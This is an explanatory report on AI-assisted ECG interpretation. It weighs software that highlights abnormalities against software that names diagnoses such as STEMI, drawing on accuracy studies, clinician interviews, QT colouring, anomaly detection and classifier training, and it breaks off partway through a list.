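# Marking abnormalities or naming diagnoses: how AI-assisted ECG reading affects the clinician's judgement

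## What an ECG shows and what software can report about it

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for about ten seconds. It is painless, cheap and quick, and it is one of the first tests for anyone with chest pain, palpitations or an unexplained faint. AlGhatrif and Lindsay (2012) note in *A brief review* that people with very different levels of training have to read ECGs.

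Most ECG machines now on sale provide a computer interpretation with the tracing. The software can mark what looks abnormal, such as a raised ST segment in three of the twelve leads, and leave the clinician to work out the cause. It can also name a condition, such as a heart attack, for the clinician to accept or reject. The clinician formally has the final word under either design, but the two designs may not leave the clinician equally able to use it.

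### What the twelve leads record

Each heartbeat begins as an electrical impulse, whose path Jenkins describes in *Automated Electrocardiography and Arrhythmia Monitoring*. The impulse starts in the sinoatrial node, the heart's natural pacemaker, and spreads through the two upper chambers, the atria. It pauses at a relay called the atrioventricular node, then runs quickly through a network of conducting fibres to the two lower chambers, the ventricles, which contract together and push blood into the arteries. Electrodes on the skin pick up the combined currents of millions of muscle cells, and the machine plots voltage on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal axis.

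A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one angle, not a wire. Ten electrodes give twelve leads, eight of them independent (Macfarlane and Kennedy, 2021, *Automated ECG Interpretation*). Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from electrodes on the limbs. The other six, V1 to V6, come from electrodes across the chest and show the heart from the front round to its left side, so a change in V2 to V4 points to the front wall.

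A normal tracing repeats the same shapes with every beat. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the atria activate. The QRS complex is the tall spike that appears as the ventricles activate. The line then runs close to its baseline during the ST segment and rises again in the T wave as the ventricles recover. Readers also measure the intervals between certain points on the tracing. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and reflects how long the impulse takes to reach the ventricles. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave and covers the ventricles' activation and recovery. If it is too long, dangerous rhythms become more likely.

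A computer receives an ECG as a grid of numbers. Ten seconds of twelve leads, each sampled 500 times a second, produces 60,000 numbers, according to Attia, Harmon and colleagues in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*. Some programs also use the patient's age and sex, but programs generally have no information about why the patient came in.

### One tracing, two reports

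Two systems may measure the same voltages on an ECG but report them differently. When the ST segment sits above the baseline in leads V2 to V4, one system may report "ST elevation, V2 to V4" and another "acute anterior STEMI". A STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) is a heart attack usually caused by a sudden blockage of a coronary artery, which doctors try to reopen quickly.

The second report goes beyond what the voltages show, because ST elevation has several causes. Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, can raise the segment, typically across many leads. Early repolarisation, a pattern common in healthy young people that usually needs no treatment, can also raise it. An old heart attack can leave an aneurysm, a scarred and bulging stretch of heart wall, and the ST segment may stay raised over it for years. The shape of the curve helps to distinguish these causes,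 but clinicians often need the patient's symptoms, a blood test or an earlier ECG to tell them apart.

*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of software naming the wrong diagnosis. A healthy 37-year-old man with no symptoms had an ECG at an employment check-up, and the machine printed "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall". The Japanese task force attributed the error to low R waves (the upward part of the QRS complex) in V1 to V3 and slight ST elevation in V4 and V5, the latter probably from early repolarisation. A report of slight ST elevation would have been correct, but someone would still have had to decide whether it mattered.

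### The ladder of outputs

"Marking" and "naming" are the two ends of a longer range. Software can report any of the following, each of which commits it to more than the one before:

1. A measurement, such as a QT interval of 480 milliseconds or an ST segment 0.2 millivolts above baseline in V3.
2. A marked region: a highlight over part of the tracing, with no words attached.
3. A named finding, meaning a feature of the tracing itself, such as "ST elevation, V2 to V4".
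4. A diagnosis that the tracing defines. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of beating, the P waves vanish and the beats come irregularly. In bundle branch block the impulse reaches one ventricle late and the QRS complex widens. The ECG is the ordinary proof of both.
5. A condition that needs evidence from beyond the tracing, such as a heart attack.
6. A condition that no human reader can see on the tracing. Attia and colleagues give as examples a weakly pumping heart and atrial fibrillation that comes and goes and is absent while the machine is recording.

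The first three are marking and the last two are naming. Diagnoses defined by the tracing itself are harder to classify. "Atrial fibrillation", for example, is a name and leads to treatment, but a competent reader can confirm it from the tracing alone.

The boundary between marking an abnormality and naming a diagnosis is no clearer at the next level down. In *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, Sau and Ng describe a conventional program that measures the PR interval and prints "first degree heart block" if it exceeds 200 milliseconds. Only a cut-off separates the measurement from the diagnosis. Left ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber, is a physical condition of the muscle that an ultrasound scan can check. But *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* lists "voltage criteria"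 for hypertrophy among its labels for the form of the tracing, alongside inverted T waves. The label table published by PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, flags "long QT-interval" and "non-specific ST changes" as both "diagnostic" and "form".

Katoh and colleagues complain that ECG machines sometimes print clinical diagnoses and ECG abnormalities at the same level. A machine may report a slight change in lead V1 or V2 as "Brugada syndrome suspected", naming an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death, and the patient may be urgently referred to a specialist. It may report a similar tracing as "RSR′ pattern", which only describes a notch in the QRS complex, though at medical check-ups even labels like this have often come with the advice "re-examination required".

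### Types A, B and C

In 1977, at the Tenth Bethesda Conference, on "optimal electrocardiography", American cardiologists proposed sorting ECG statements into three types. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007) describes the scheme, which GE uses for its own widely installed program. Type A statements refer to a lesion or disease state, such as a heart attack or hypertrophy, and can be tested against evidence from outside the ECG, such as a scan, a blood test or the patient's outcome. Type B statements concern the heart's electrical behaviour (rhythm and conduction), and the ECG is the main way of detecting it. Type C statements are purely descriptive, such as "left axis deviation" or "non-specific ST-T abnormality".

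The conference separated findings from conditions by asking what would prove a statement true, which is a sensible test. The finding "ST elevation, V2 to V4" is a type C statement, and the condition "acute anterior STEMI" is type A. Type B is a separate category for statements that fall between the two.

The scheme does not settle the design question, though. GE uses the types to choose reference data for testing each statement, not to decide which statements a clinician should see, and its program issues all of them. The scheme does not cover highlights without words. Type A also includes both a heart attack with obvious ST elevation and a weak heart that leaves no visible trace, although a clinician can check the software's statement against the tracing only for the heart attack. GE warns in its manual against forcing a program to call an ECG positive when the abnormality does not show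 in the signal, since this would raise too many false alarms. Networks of the kind Attia and colleagues review, however, are built to find signals that no reader had noticed.

The conference also did not standardise the vocabulary. Ten years later, *Computerized ECG Interpretation (1987)* reported that experts might still describe the same ST and T wave changes as normal, as non-specific, or as suggesting ischaemia (poor blood supply), a salt imbalance or an effect of the heart drug digitalis.

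The American Heart Association and two other American cardiology bodies made the next serious attempt. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Mason, Hancock and Gettes, 2007) lists 117 primary statements, which can stand alone, and a shorter set of secondary statements, which cannot. "ST deviation" is primary, and a reader may add "suggests acute pericarditis", "consider acute ischemia" or "consider left ventricular aneurysm" to it. The result is nearly the same as this report's running example, with the uncertainty made explicit. But "early repolarization" and "anterior MI" (myocardial infarction, or heart attack) are also primary statements. The rules therefore allow a heart attack to be reported on its own but pericarditis only as a possible explanation of a stated finding, even though both diagnoses need evidence from outside the ECG just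 as much.

Machine learning has widened the choice of what ECG software can report. A neural network learns from labelled ECGs, and Sau and Ng point out that the label can be an ECG abnormality, such as left bundle branch block, or a cardiac diagnosis, such as a weak left ventricle. Developers often use whatever labels the hospital already had. *CODE-II*, for example, a large dataset for training ECG software, has 66 classes in ten groups, which include technical faults, rhythms and "ischemia/infarction".

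### Computer reading since the 1950s

Hubert Pipberger began the first project in 1957 at a veterans' hospital in Washington. His early program only found the waves and measured them. Later versions attached a probability to each diagnosis, with the probabilities adding up to one. Cesar Caceres started a rival effort in the same city in 1959, using the twelve leads and clinicians' ordinary criteria. According to Jenkins, processing a single lead took 64 minutes of computer time.

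Almost from the beginning, some ECG programs described the trace and others gave a diagnosis. Jenkins mentions a system from the 1960s whose readings of wave shape were "electrical" rather than clinical. Another program of the period printed "anterior myocardial infarction" from measurements that technicians had made by hand and punched onto cards. Diagnosis became the usual approach. Companies in the United States processed more than 200,000 ECGs by computer in 1970, and Glasgow Royal Infirmary was routinely using a hospital minicomputer for this work by about 1971. Marquette, which GE later bought, released its 12SL program in 1980 and two years later put it in a bedside machine that gave an interpretation in under ten seconds. By 1991 the program was running in ambulance defibrillators.

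Makers of ECG software have always told doctors to check its interpretations, a step called over-reading. GE's manual labels every interpretation "unconfirmed" until a physician has edited it, because the program will make mistakes and lacks the full clinical picture.

Over-reading also makes the early accuracy figures hard to trust. The punched-card program processed 4,469 ECGs, and the cardiologist who over-read them disagreed with its reading of 19. When a Denver project evaluated a different program in 1969, the program's readings completely matched the cardiologist's on 42% of tracings. The programs differed, and the strictness of the comparison surely did too. But a cardiologist who starts from the computer's answer may also be inclined to leave it unchanged. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

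### How often the software is wrong

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Most programs use a threshold, and moving it raises one and lowers the other. Katoh and colleagues suspect that manufacturers set their criteria a little wide for fear of missing something serious, which would help to explain why the software reported a heart attack in the 37-year-old.

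A test whose sensitivity and specificity sound high can still produce mostly false alarms. Macfarlane and Kennedy imagine 10,000 people, 500 of whom have an abnormality, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The test would find 400 of the 500 but also flag 1,900 healthy people, so only about 17% of its positive results would be correct.

*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study, estimates how often conventional software errs in ordinary use. It covered 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints, all recorded on one model of machine. Trained students read the tracings, and two cardiologists who could not see the software's interpretations verified the readings. About 39% of the automatic interpretations were wrong, though the paper counts 208 misread tracings in one place and 193 in another, so the true share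 may be nearer 37%. Among the 193, the software missed a finding that was present in 112 and reported one that was absent in 111, so about 30 contained both kinds of error. It missed signs of ischaemia in 43 and reported them when they were absent in 31. It misread 46% of tracings from patients aged 60 and over, compared with 32% from younger patients.

The 39% figure is startlingly high, and it shouldn't be applied to every setting. Katoh and colleagues reviewed 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups and judged only 1,108 of the automatic diagnoses inappropriate, or 2.2%. But most people at a check-up have a normal heart and a clean tracing, which is the easiest kind for a program to read, and "inappropriate" is probably a looser standard than "incorrect". Kraik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the software misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs, about 10%. The type of error also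 depends on who is being tested. Mistakes about atrial fibrillation at the check-ups were mostly false alarms, whereas in a series of misread tracings from a heart clinic, the software had more often missed it.

How accurate a program appears depends on the standard used to judge it. In the 1980s a European project assembled ECGs from 1,220 patients whose true condition doctors had documented. In 1991 it scored the leading programs against those clinical facts and again against the opinion of eight cardiologists. The rankings differed, with programs built on fixed rules scoring better against the cardiologists' opinion and programs built on probabilities scoring better against the clinical facts. Macfarlane and Kennedy give an example of how this can happen, in which a patient has an enlarged left ventricle but an unremarkable ECG. The rule-based program and the cardiologist both call the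 ECG normal, so they agree even though both have missed the enlargement.

The Polish figure measures how often the software failed to match a cardiologist's reading of the tracing. That is the right test for a finding or a rhythm, but it is not enough for a diagnosis such as "acute anterior STEMI", because the cardiologist can also be wrong about whether an artery is blocked.

### Four tests of being in the decision loop

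People in this field want the clinician to stay "in the loop", but that can mean no more than signing the printout. A stricter definition has four parts, each of which could be measured in an experiment.

The clinician forms their own reading of the tracing instead of simply taking the software's. The most obvious way to do this is to write the reading down before the software's output appears.

Anyone who reads ECGs can check "ST elevation, V2 to V4" against the tracing in a few seconds. To check "acute anterior STEMI", they also need information about the patient. If the software reports a weak heart that nobody can see on the tracing, they need an ultrasound to check it.

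Clinicians who can check the software's output may still fail to overrule it when it is wrong. A busy or junior doctor may not check, or may check and still defer to the software. This can be measured by how often clinicians reject incorrect outputs, together with how often they reject correct ones. Both rates are needed because a doctor who disregarded every output would score perfectly on the first.

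A clinician who reads ECGs well with the software this year may read them worse without it in five years if the software has been doing the reading. Testing whether clinicians have kept their skill means having them read ECGs with the software switched off, ideally after months or years of using it.

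## The case for marking abnormalities and leaving the diagnosis to the clinician

Supporters of marking argue that software given only the tracing should report only findings a doctor can check on it and leave the diagnosis to someone who has met the patient.

The argument would still apply if the software improved. Imagine 100 patients whose tracings show practically the same raised ST segment. Seventy are having a heart attack and 30 have harmless early repolarisation. A program that receives only the tracing has to give all 100 the same output, so it will be wrong about 30 of them if it names a heart attack and about 70 if it names early repolarisation. More training data can't help, because nothing in the signal separates the two groups. The description "ST elevation, V2 to V4" is correct for all 100. A doctor can then start to tell the patients apart by seeing, for example, that one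 is grey and sweating while another has come for a work medical.

If the program instead printed a probability, such as "heart attack, 70%", the figure would hold only for patients like these 100, most of whom presumably came to hospital with chest pain. Among people at a routine check-up whose tracings show the same shape, the share with a heart attack might be 2%. Experiments are needed to measure how often real tracings are this ambiguous.

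### What the Manchester clinicians said

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 clinicians whether AI should highlight abnormalities on the ECG, such as ST elevation, or specific conditions, such as STEMI. The interviews, reported in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, took place between December 2023 and April 2024. Eight of the clinicians worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology and five in anaesthesia or critical care. The others were three GPs and two junior doctors.

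Some clinicians were uneasy about an AI giving a diagnosis. One emergency doctor (P17) said that current models have only the ECG signal and so lack the context for a clinically valid diagnosis. The researchers report that marking anomalies "leaves more room for the clinician's own interpretation and decision-making". Other clinicians thought that naming conditions could be valuable, especially for training, provided the software was reliable.

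This is weak evidence for a preference. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues don't say how many clinicians took each side, so "divided" could mean 12 against 11 or 20 against 3. They paraphrase P17 instead of quoting, and it isn't clear whether the point about "more room" came from P17, from several people or from the researchers' own reading of the interviews. They recruited a convenience sample through mailing lists and word of mouth, and say they don't aim to generalise from it. Hughes-Noehrer and Jay (2024) have published the transcripts in *ECG-X*, so someone else could count how many clinicians took each side.

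The examples shown in the interviews may also have biased the answers. The researchers showed clinicians marked ECGs that their own group had designed and asked how these compared with current computer readings. Most of the clinicians already distrusted those readings, and one said that ignoring them was "probably the first thing you get taught". The clinicians may therefore have liked the marked ECGs because they preferred marks to named diagnoses, or just because the marked ECGs were a new alternative to readings they distrusted.

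Other parts of the interviews arguably support marking more strongly than the divided answer does. P22, a junior doctor, described being terrified by an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI". "For the life of me, I could not see the STEMI," P22 said. The printed diagnosis didn't show P22 where to look. A highlight on three leads would have given a junior doctor something specific to agree or disagree with, even if the highlight was wrong. P04, a consultant in anaesthesia and critical care, feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if software gave them diagnoses. With marks, doctors still have to work out what the abnormality means. Whether that maintains their skill is a separate question, which an experiment in Würzburg addressed by comparing marks with named diagnoses.

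The same interviews also complicate the case for marking. Most of the clinicians did not much mind whether they could understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. P16, who signs off ECGs for an emergency department, wanted "to know less, because we are overwhelmed with so many things". Clinicians like these object to printed diagnoses because the diagnoses are so often wrong, so better software would remove their objection. It would not remove P17's, because a more accurate reading of the voltages would still leave out the patient's symptoms and history.

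*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) offers some independent support from interviews with 12 doctors in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or almost daily. Like P17, one doctor said from experience with the existing software that the shape of a tracing may resemble a particular diagnosis, but that to a human who considers the bigger picture "it's more likely to be another diagnosis". Another wanted to know which part of the ECG an algorithm had used. The doctors were generally more receptive to AI as a second reader or a measuring aid than as an independent decision-maker. However, none had used the newer AI systems at work, and eight of the 12 were recruited through referrals from the first four, so they may have shared a professional circle and its opinions.

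One Stockholm doctor's complaint counts against marking. The doctor gets irritated when the machine prints "Nonspecific ST-T changes" for changes the doctor has already seen and dismissed. The printout reports a finding without naming a disease, as advocates of marking recommend, yet this experienced reader found it useless.

### Colouring the QT interval

As their example of a marked ECG, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues reproduce a tracing filled with cool colours where the QT interval is normal and warm colours where it is too long. In *Pseudo-colouring an ECG enables lay people to detect QT-interval prolongation*, Alahmadi, Davies and colleagues (2020) explain how the colouring works and test it on people with no ECG training. Caroline Jay co-wrote both papers.

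The colouring is meant to reveal a lengthened QT interval, a side effect of common drugs, including some antibiotics, antihistamines and antidepressants. It can set off torsades de pointes, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. The interval is hard to judge by eye, partly because people are poor at comparing horizontal lengths and partly because the safe length gets shorter as the heart rate rises. It is also hard to measure with software, which has to find the end of the T wave, because the same drugs often flatten or distort that wave. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a study in which a widely used program missed the prolongation in 52.5% of affected patients.

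Their method avoids looking for the T wave at all:

1. The program finds the tallest point of each heartbeat, the R peak, in lead II. It starts counting time 20 milliseconds earlier, roughly where the QRS complex begins.
2. It calculates the heart rate and looks up the QT length at which risk begins for that rate. The figure comes from a chart called the QT nomogram, which other researchers had drawn by comparing 129 cases of drug-induced torsades with controls.
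3. It divides the time around that risk line into nine bands of 40 milliseconds, the width of one small square on ECG paper. The band at the line is dark orange, and the two later ones are red and dark red. The earlier ones run back through orange, yellow, lime, green and blue to purple.
4. It fills the area under the trace with these colours.

The reader then looks at the colour where the T wave ends. In one tracing from the study, the heart rate was 94 beats a minute and the QT interval was 410 milliseconds, which put the end of the T wave on the risk line, in dark orange. In another, the rate was 47 and the interval was 419 milliseconds, which put the end of the T wave in yellow, about 80 milliseconds short of the line for that rate. A reader could see from the colours, without doing any arithmetic, that the longer interval was the safer one, and could check the colours by counting the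 squares.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited 43 university students and staff who said they knew nothing about reading ECGs, and trained them for 15 minutes. Each person then judged 40 tracings as normal or abnormal, with and without colour. Half the tracings were at or past the risk line. With the ordinary layout, colour raised the readers' sensitivity from 63% to 83% and lowered their specificity from 94% to 90%. It also cut their average time per tracing from 8.6 seconds to 7.9. Colour reduced how far an interval had to exceed the risk line before readers called it abnormal three times out of four, from about 51 milliseconds to about 7.

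The readers also rated their confidence, from which the researchers calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect reading 1. Colour raised the AUROC from 0.895 to 0.935.

The small loss of specificity matters more outside the laboratory, where most people are not at risk. If 20 people in 1,000 had a dangerous QT interval, then at the study's rates colour would help readers find about 17 of them instead of 13, but false alarms would rise from about 59 to 98. The increase may be partly due to the colour scheme, because orange begins 40 milliseconds before the risk line and the training had taught people to treat warm colours as a sign of prolongation. Many doctors would probably accept the extra false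 alarms, because this drug side effect can kill without warning.

The experiment shows only that untrained people can read the display. The same nomogram set the colours and the right answers, so readers who followed the colours correctly were almost certain to answer correctly. The tracings were of high quality, came from healthy volunteers in a drug trial and included no heart rates above 96 beats per minute. Nobody in the study saw the words "long QT interval" printed above the trace, which might have worked as well as the colours or better.

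QT colouring is also an unusually easy case for marking. It deals with one interval in one lead, and doctors already had a chart showing where the danger begins, which most ECG abnormalities lack.

### Marking whatever looks unlike a normal ECG

Anomaly detection software learns what normal ECGs look like and marks whatever departs from them, so it doesn't need a rule for every possible abnormality. Writing those rules would take a long time, and the list would never be complete.

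Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiograms*, trained a network this way on 346,353 normal ECGs from hospital practice in Shanghai. During training, the program blanks out parts of an ECG and the network fills them in from what remains. Some blanks are scattered across the recording, and one covers a continuous stretch of a single heartbeat, so the network has to learn both the normal rhythm and the shape of a normal beat. The program then compares the restored signal with the original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This is called self-supervised learning because the hidden signal serves as the answer, so no doctor has to label abnormalities.

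A network trained only on normal hearts is good at restoring normal signals. Given an abnormal tracing, it tends to produce something closer to a healthy one, and the gap between the restored and the recorded signal shows where the tracing is odd. The core of the score at each point *k* is:

score = (x_k − x̂_k)² / σ_k

Here x_k is the recorded voltage, x̂_k is the restored voltage and σ_k is the network's estimate of how hard that point is to restore. Dividing by σ_k makes a gap between the two voltages count for less where even normal signals are hard to restore. The network could make every gap count for less by assigning a high σ_k everywhere, so training adds a penalty, log σ_k, that grows with σ_k.

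The full score at a point is the sum of three terms. The first two apply the formula to the whole recording and to the single heartbeat. The third is the squared gap, without the division, between the original signal and a version restored with the help of the signal's smoothed trend. The average over all points is the score for the entire ECG.

Some invented numbers show how the core formula behaves:

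| Point on the tracing | Recorded (mV) | Restored (mV) | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline before the P wave | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Peak of the R wave | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ST segment | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 4.00 |

The R wave and the ST segment each differ from the restored signal by 0.2 millivolts, but the ST segment scores eight times as high because healthy ST segments stay near the baseline, while healthy R waves vary in height. If the software highlights every point that scores above 1, it marks only the ST segment. At a threshold of 0.4, it also marks the R wave, even though it may come from a thin person with a healthy heart.

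This method is attractive because it can mark types of abnormality that were not in its training data. Jiang and colleagues tested their network on 102 types, which they grouped by how common they were. The AUROC for telling abnormal ECGs from normal ones dropped only slightly, from 91.4% for the common types to 89.6% for the rare ones. Software that names conditions usually does worse on rare ones because it has been trained on so few examples. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that a naming network trained in the ordinary way scored 94.0% on common types and 85.8% on rare ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a naming network has to identify which abnormality is present, while the detector only has to indicate that there is one.

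The drawback is that the detector doesn't distinguish dangerous abnormalities from harmless ones. The 102 types include ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes, and sinus arrhythmia, a variation in the heartbeat that is usually harmless. The score measures how far a tracing is from normal, and a harmless oddity can be further from normal than the early signs of a heart attack. For those who favor marking, this is acceptable because deciding what matters is the doctor's job, but a doctor like P16 might see it as one more thing to deal with.

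Clinicians could also have many false alarms to check. When Jiang and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of abnormal ECGs, 75.6% of the flagged ECGs were abnormal. But half the ECGs in their test were abnormal, and the figures imply that the software also flagged about 29% of the normal ones. At the same threshold, in a clinic where one ECG in ten is abnormal, only about a quarter of the flagged ECGs would be abnormal.

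### How well the marks land

Flagging an ECG as abnormal is easier than marking the abnormal part. Two experienced cardiologists outlined the abnormal stretches in 500 ECGs by hand. To test the software's marks, Jiang and colleagues compared its scores with these outlines and reported an AUROC of 76.5% and a Dice coefficient of 65.3%.

The AUROC here is for points on the tracing, not whole ECGs. Given one random point from inside the cardiologists' outlines and one from outside, the software scores the inside point higher about 76% of the time. Its AUROC for whole ECGs was 91.2%, so it is much better at detecting that something is wrong than at showing where.

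The Dice coefficient measures how much two marked areas overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 100% means a perfect match. If a cardiologist and the software each mark 100 milliseconds of a tracing and the score is 65%, their marks overlap for 65 milliseconds. The software also marked 35 milliseconds that the cardiologist considered normal and missed 35 milliseconds that the cardiologist marked.

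Even a Dice coefficient of 65.3% is less impressive than it sounds. One rival method in the same test scored 51.1% with an AUROC of 52.5%, barely better than chance, so nearly random marks could score about 50% on these ECGs. The best rival scored 58.0%, which makes the new method a real but modest improvement.

Some of the mismatch may be harmless. Jiang and colleagues say that the cardiologists' outlines were broad, while the software reacts to abrupt changes and marks narrower stretches. A highlight on the steepest part of an abnormal QRS complex would still lead a reader to the right beat. The overlap figures can't distinguish a mark that is a little too narrow from one in the wrong lead, though only the second would mislead a reader.

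A highlight of this quality means that the tracing near it probably differs from a normal ECG. Its exact boundaries mean very little. An unmarked stretch may still be abnormal, so the clinician has to read the whole tracing anyway. Some abnormalities, such as a slow heart rate, are also properties of the entire recording, so a highlight can't point to them.

Later work has greatly reduced the computation needed to mark abnormalities, but has barely improved the accuracy of the marks. *Multi-scale Masked Autoencoder for Electrocardiogram Anomaly Detection* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler program built at a Beijing heart hospital. The program cuts a ten-second ECG into 40 pieces, hides a quarter of them and has the network restore what is missing. It repeats this with different pieces hidden and averages the squared errors at each point. On 400 ECGs from the public PTB-XL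 collection that cardiologists had annotated, its AUROC for locating abnormalities was 0.749, against 0.747 for the Shanghai group's method. It did not have to find the individual heartbeats first, which can be difficult on a noisy tracing. It also needed about one seventy-eighth of the computation, which would help a clinic with old computers.

The 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues repeats the earlier localisation figures, 76.5% and 65.3%. By then the group was also using the anomaly detector to prepare a network that names conditions, and training the two together raised the AUROC for rare types to 94.7%. When the group that developed these marks tested its system on cardiologists in a simulated emergency setting, it gave them the system's five most likely diagnoses. The cardiologists were right 84.0% of the time with that list, compared with 77.3% without it. The case for anomaly marks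 still rests on how well they overlap with cardiologists' outlines, and a good overlap doesn't guarantee that a doctor will read the ECG better.

### What a mark may hide

P04, the consultant who worried about doctors losing practice, was also wary of marks. If the software draws attention to one thing, P04 said, "you'd be necessarily neglecting another area", and it might also cut short the doctor's own interpretation. This objection challenges the main argument for marking, that it leaves the clinician free to judge, because a bright patch on V3 already directs the clinician's attention there.

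The QT experiment gives some reason to take the worry seriously. Alahmadi and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes and found that colour focused attention on the parts of the tracing that matter for the QT interval. This had no downside in that test, because the readers saw a single lead and had only one question to answer. A doctor in an emergency department has to read twelve leads without knowing in advance what to look for. If the software highlights a harmless extra beat in lead II, the doctor may spend less time on a slightly raised ST segment in aVL. The localisation figures show that this risk is more than theoretical, because software that so often ranks a normal point above an abnormal one will sometimes draw the eye to the wrong place.

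Marks can persuade as well as distract. P01, a trainee in anaesthesia, said that seeing part of the tracing highlighted "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". P01 seems to have meant this as a point in favour. But a misplaced highlight would also add weight, and doctors may find it harder to dismiss than the line printed at the top of the page, which they were taught in medical school to ignore.

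The Manchester clinicians suggested making the support available on demand, through filters or buttons. Some feared losing access to the original signal once software had processed it, and a switch would resolve that concern completely, because turning the marks off shows the plain tracing. It would do less to limit the marks' influence on where the doctor looks. A doctor who opens the ECG with the marks showing has already seen them, and turning them off won't undo that. The switch helps most if the marks are off by default and the doctor reads the plain tracing before turning them on. That takes longer, so busy doctors have good reason to turn the marks on first.

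## The case for naming the condition

Highlighting a change on three leads helps only a doctor who knows what the change means. Many do not, and in an emergency even those who do may have no time to think it through. Naming the condition saves them from having to interpret the change and suggests a treatment.

### How well clinicians read ECGs

In 2020 Cook and colleagues pooled 78 studies of ECG reading with more than 10,000 participants. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, medical students read 42% of tracings correctly, residents (doctors in specialist training) 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. Training helped, but the median score afterwards was still only 67%.

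These figures depend heavily on which tracings the researchers chose. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information on the accuracy*, note that scores in the pooled studies ran from 4% to 95%. In their own test, which was at the hard end, 19 doctors in Tianjin read 50 ECGs from cardiology inpatients with no information about the patients. The average score was 30%. The best cardiologist got 37 right and two trainees got five each. Everyday tracings are easier, so the result doesn't show how often doctors misread ECGs in routine practice. *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* gives a rough idea of the consequences, citing research that found major errors in up to 33% of readings and inappropriate care after up to 11%.

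Experience makes a large difference to how accurately people read ECGs. In one test covered by *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research*, consultants scored 97.8% and students 52.2%. A student who sees V2 to V4 highlighted but doesn't know that a raised ST segment can mean a blocked artery learns only that something is abnormal. Printed interpretations seem to help less knowledgeable readers more. In *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare*, showing readers an interpretation raised accuracy in every professional group, by 19.9% among medical students and 10.9% among cardiology fellows.

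### What follows from a name

Guidelines call for an ECG to be recorded and read within ten minutes of arrival for anyone with a suspected heart attack. A nurse may hand the tracing to an emergency doctor who is treating someone else, and ambulance crews often have no doctor with them. In a Taiwanese study from 2021 and 2022, *Artificial intelligence-assisted remote detection of ST-elevation myocardial infarction*, software took an average of 37 seconds to send crews an answer of "STEMI" or "Not STEMI", while doctors reading remotely for other fire stations averaged 113 seconds. The doctors' times varied enormously, so a few very long waits probably account for much of the gap.

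If the diagnosis is STEMI, the hospital calls in its catheterisation team, which threads a thin tube into the coronary arteries, injects dye to find the blockage (an angiogram) and usually opens the artery with a balloon. Patients can miss treatment when nobody recognises the emergency. EMOttawa Blog's *Computer based ECG interpretation* (2021) describes a study that compared hospitals' own readings with those of a central laboratory. Where the two disagreed, patients were less likely to get aspirin, the blood thinner heparin or treatment to reopen the artery. Patients whose ST elevation the hospital had not recognised had 2.21 times the odds of dying within a year, after adjustment for other risks.

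These hospitals had overlooked a finding, so highlighting it might also have helped. But the emergency procedure starts when somebody says "STEMI", and a clinician who sees a highlight still has to make that diagnosis.

### How a classifier arrives at a name

Newer software that names conditions is usually a classifier, a program that takes in the whole tracing and gives a score for each condition on a fixed list. Developers build one roughly like this:

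1. They collect ECGs and label each one 1 if the patient had the condition and 0 if not. The label can be a cardiologist's reading of the tracing or the result of a later test. Queen of Hearts, a program from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, learned from more than 18,000 ECGs with angiogram results as the reference, according to Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence*.
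2. They pass each ECG through a neural network. The early layers respond to simple shapes, such as a steep slope, and later layers combine these into patterns across beats and leads. Nobody tells the network which shapes matter.
3. The last layer produces a raw score, z, for each condition. A formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 0 gives 0.5 and a raw score of 2 gives 0.88.
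4. The training program compares each p with the label, y, and works out a penalty: −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. If the patient really had a heart attack, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30. The program adjusts the network to bring down the average penalty over all the ECGs.
5. The developers choose a threshold for each condition. When p is above it, the software prints the name.

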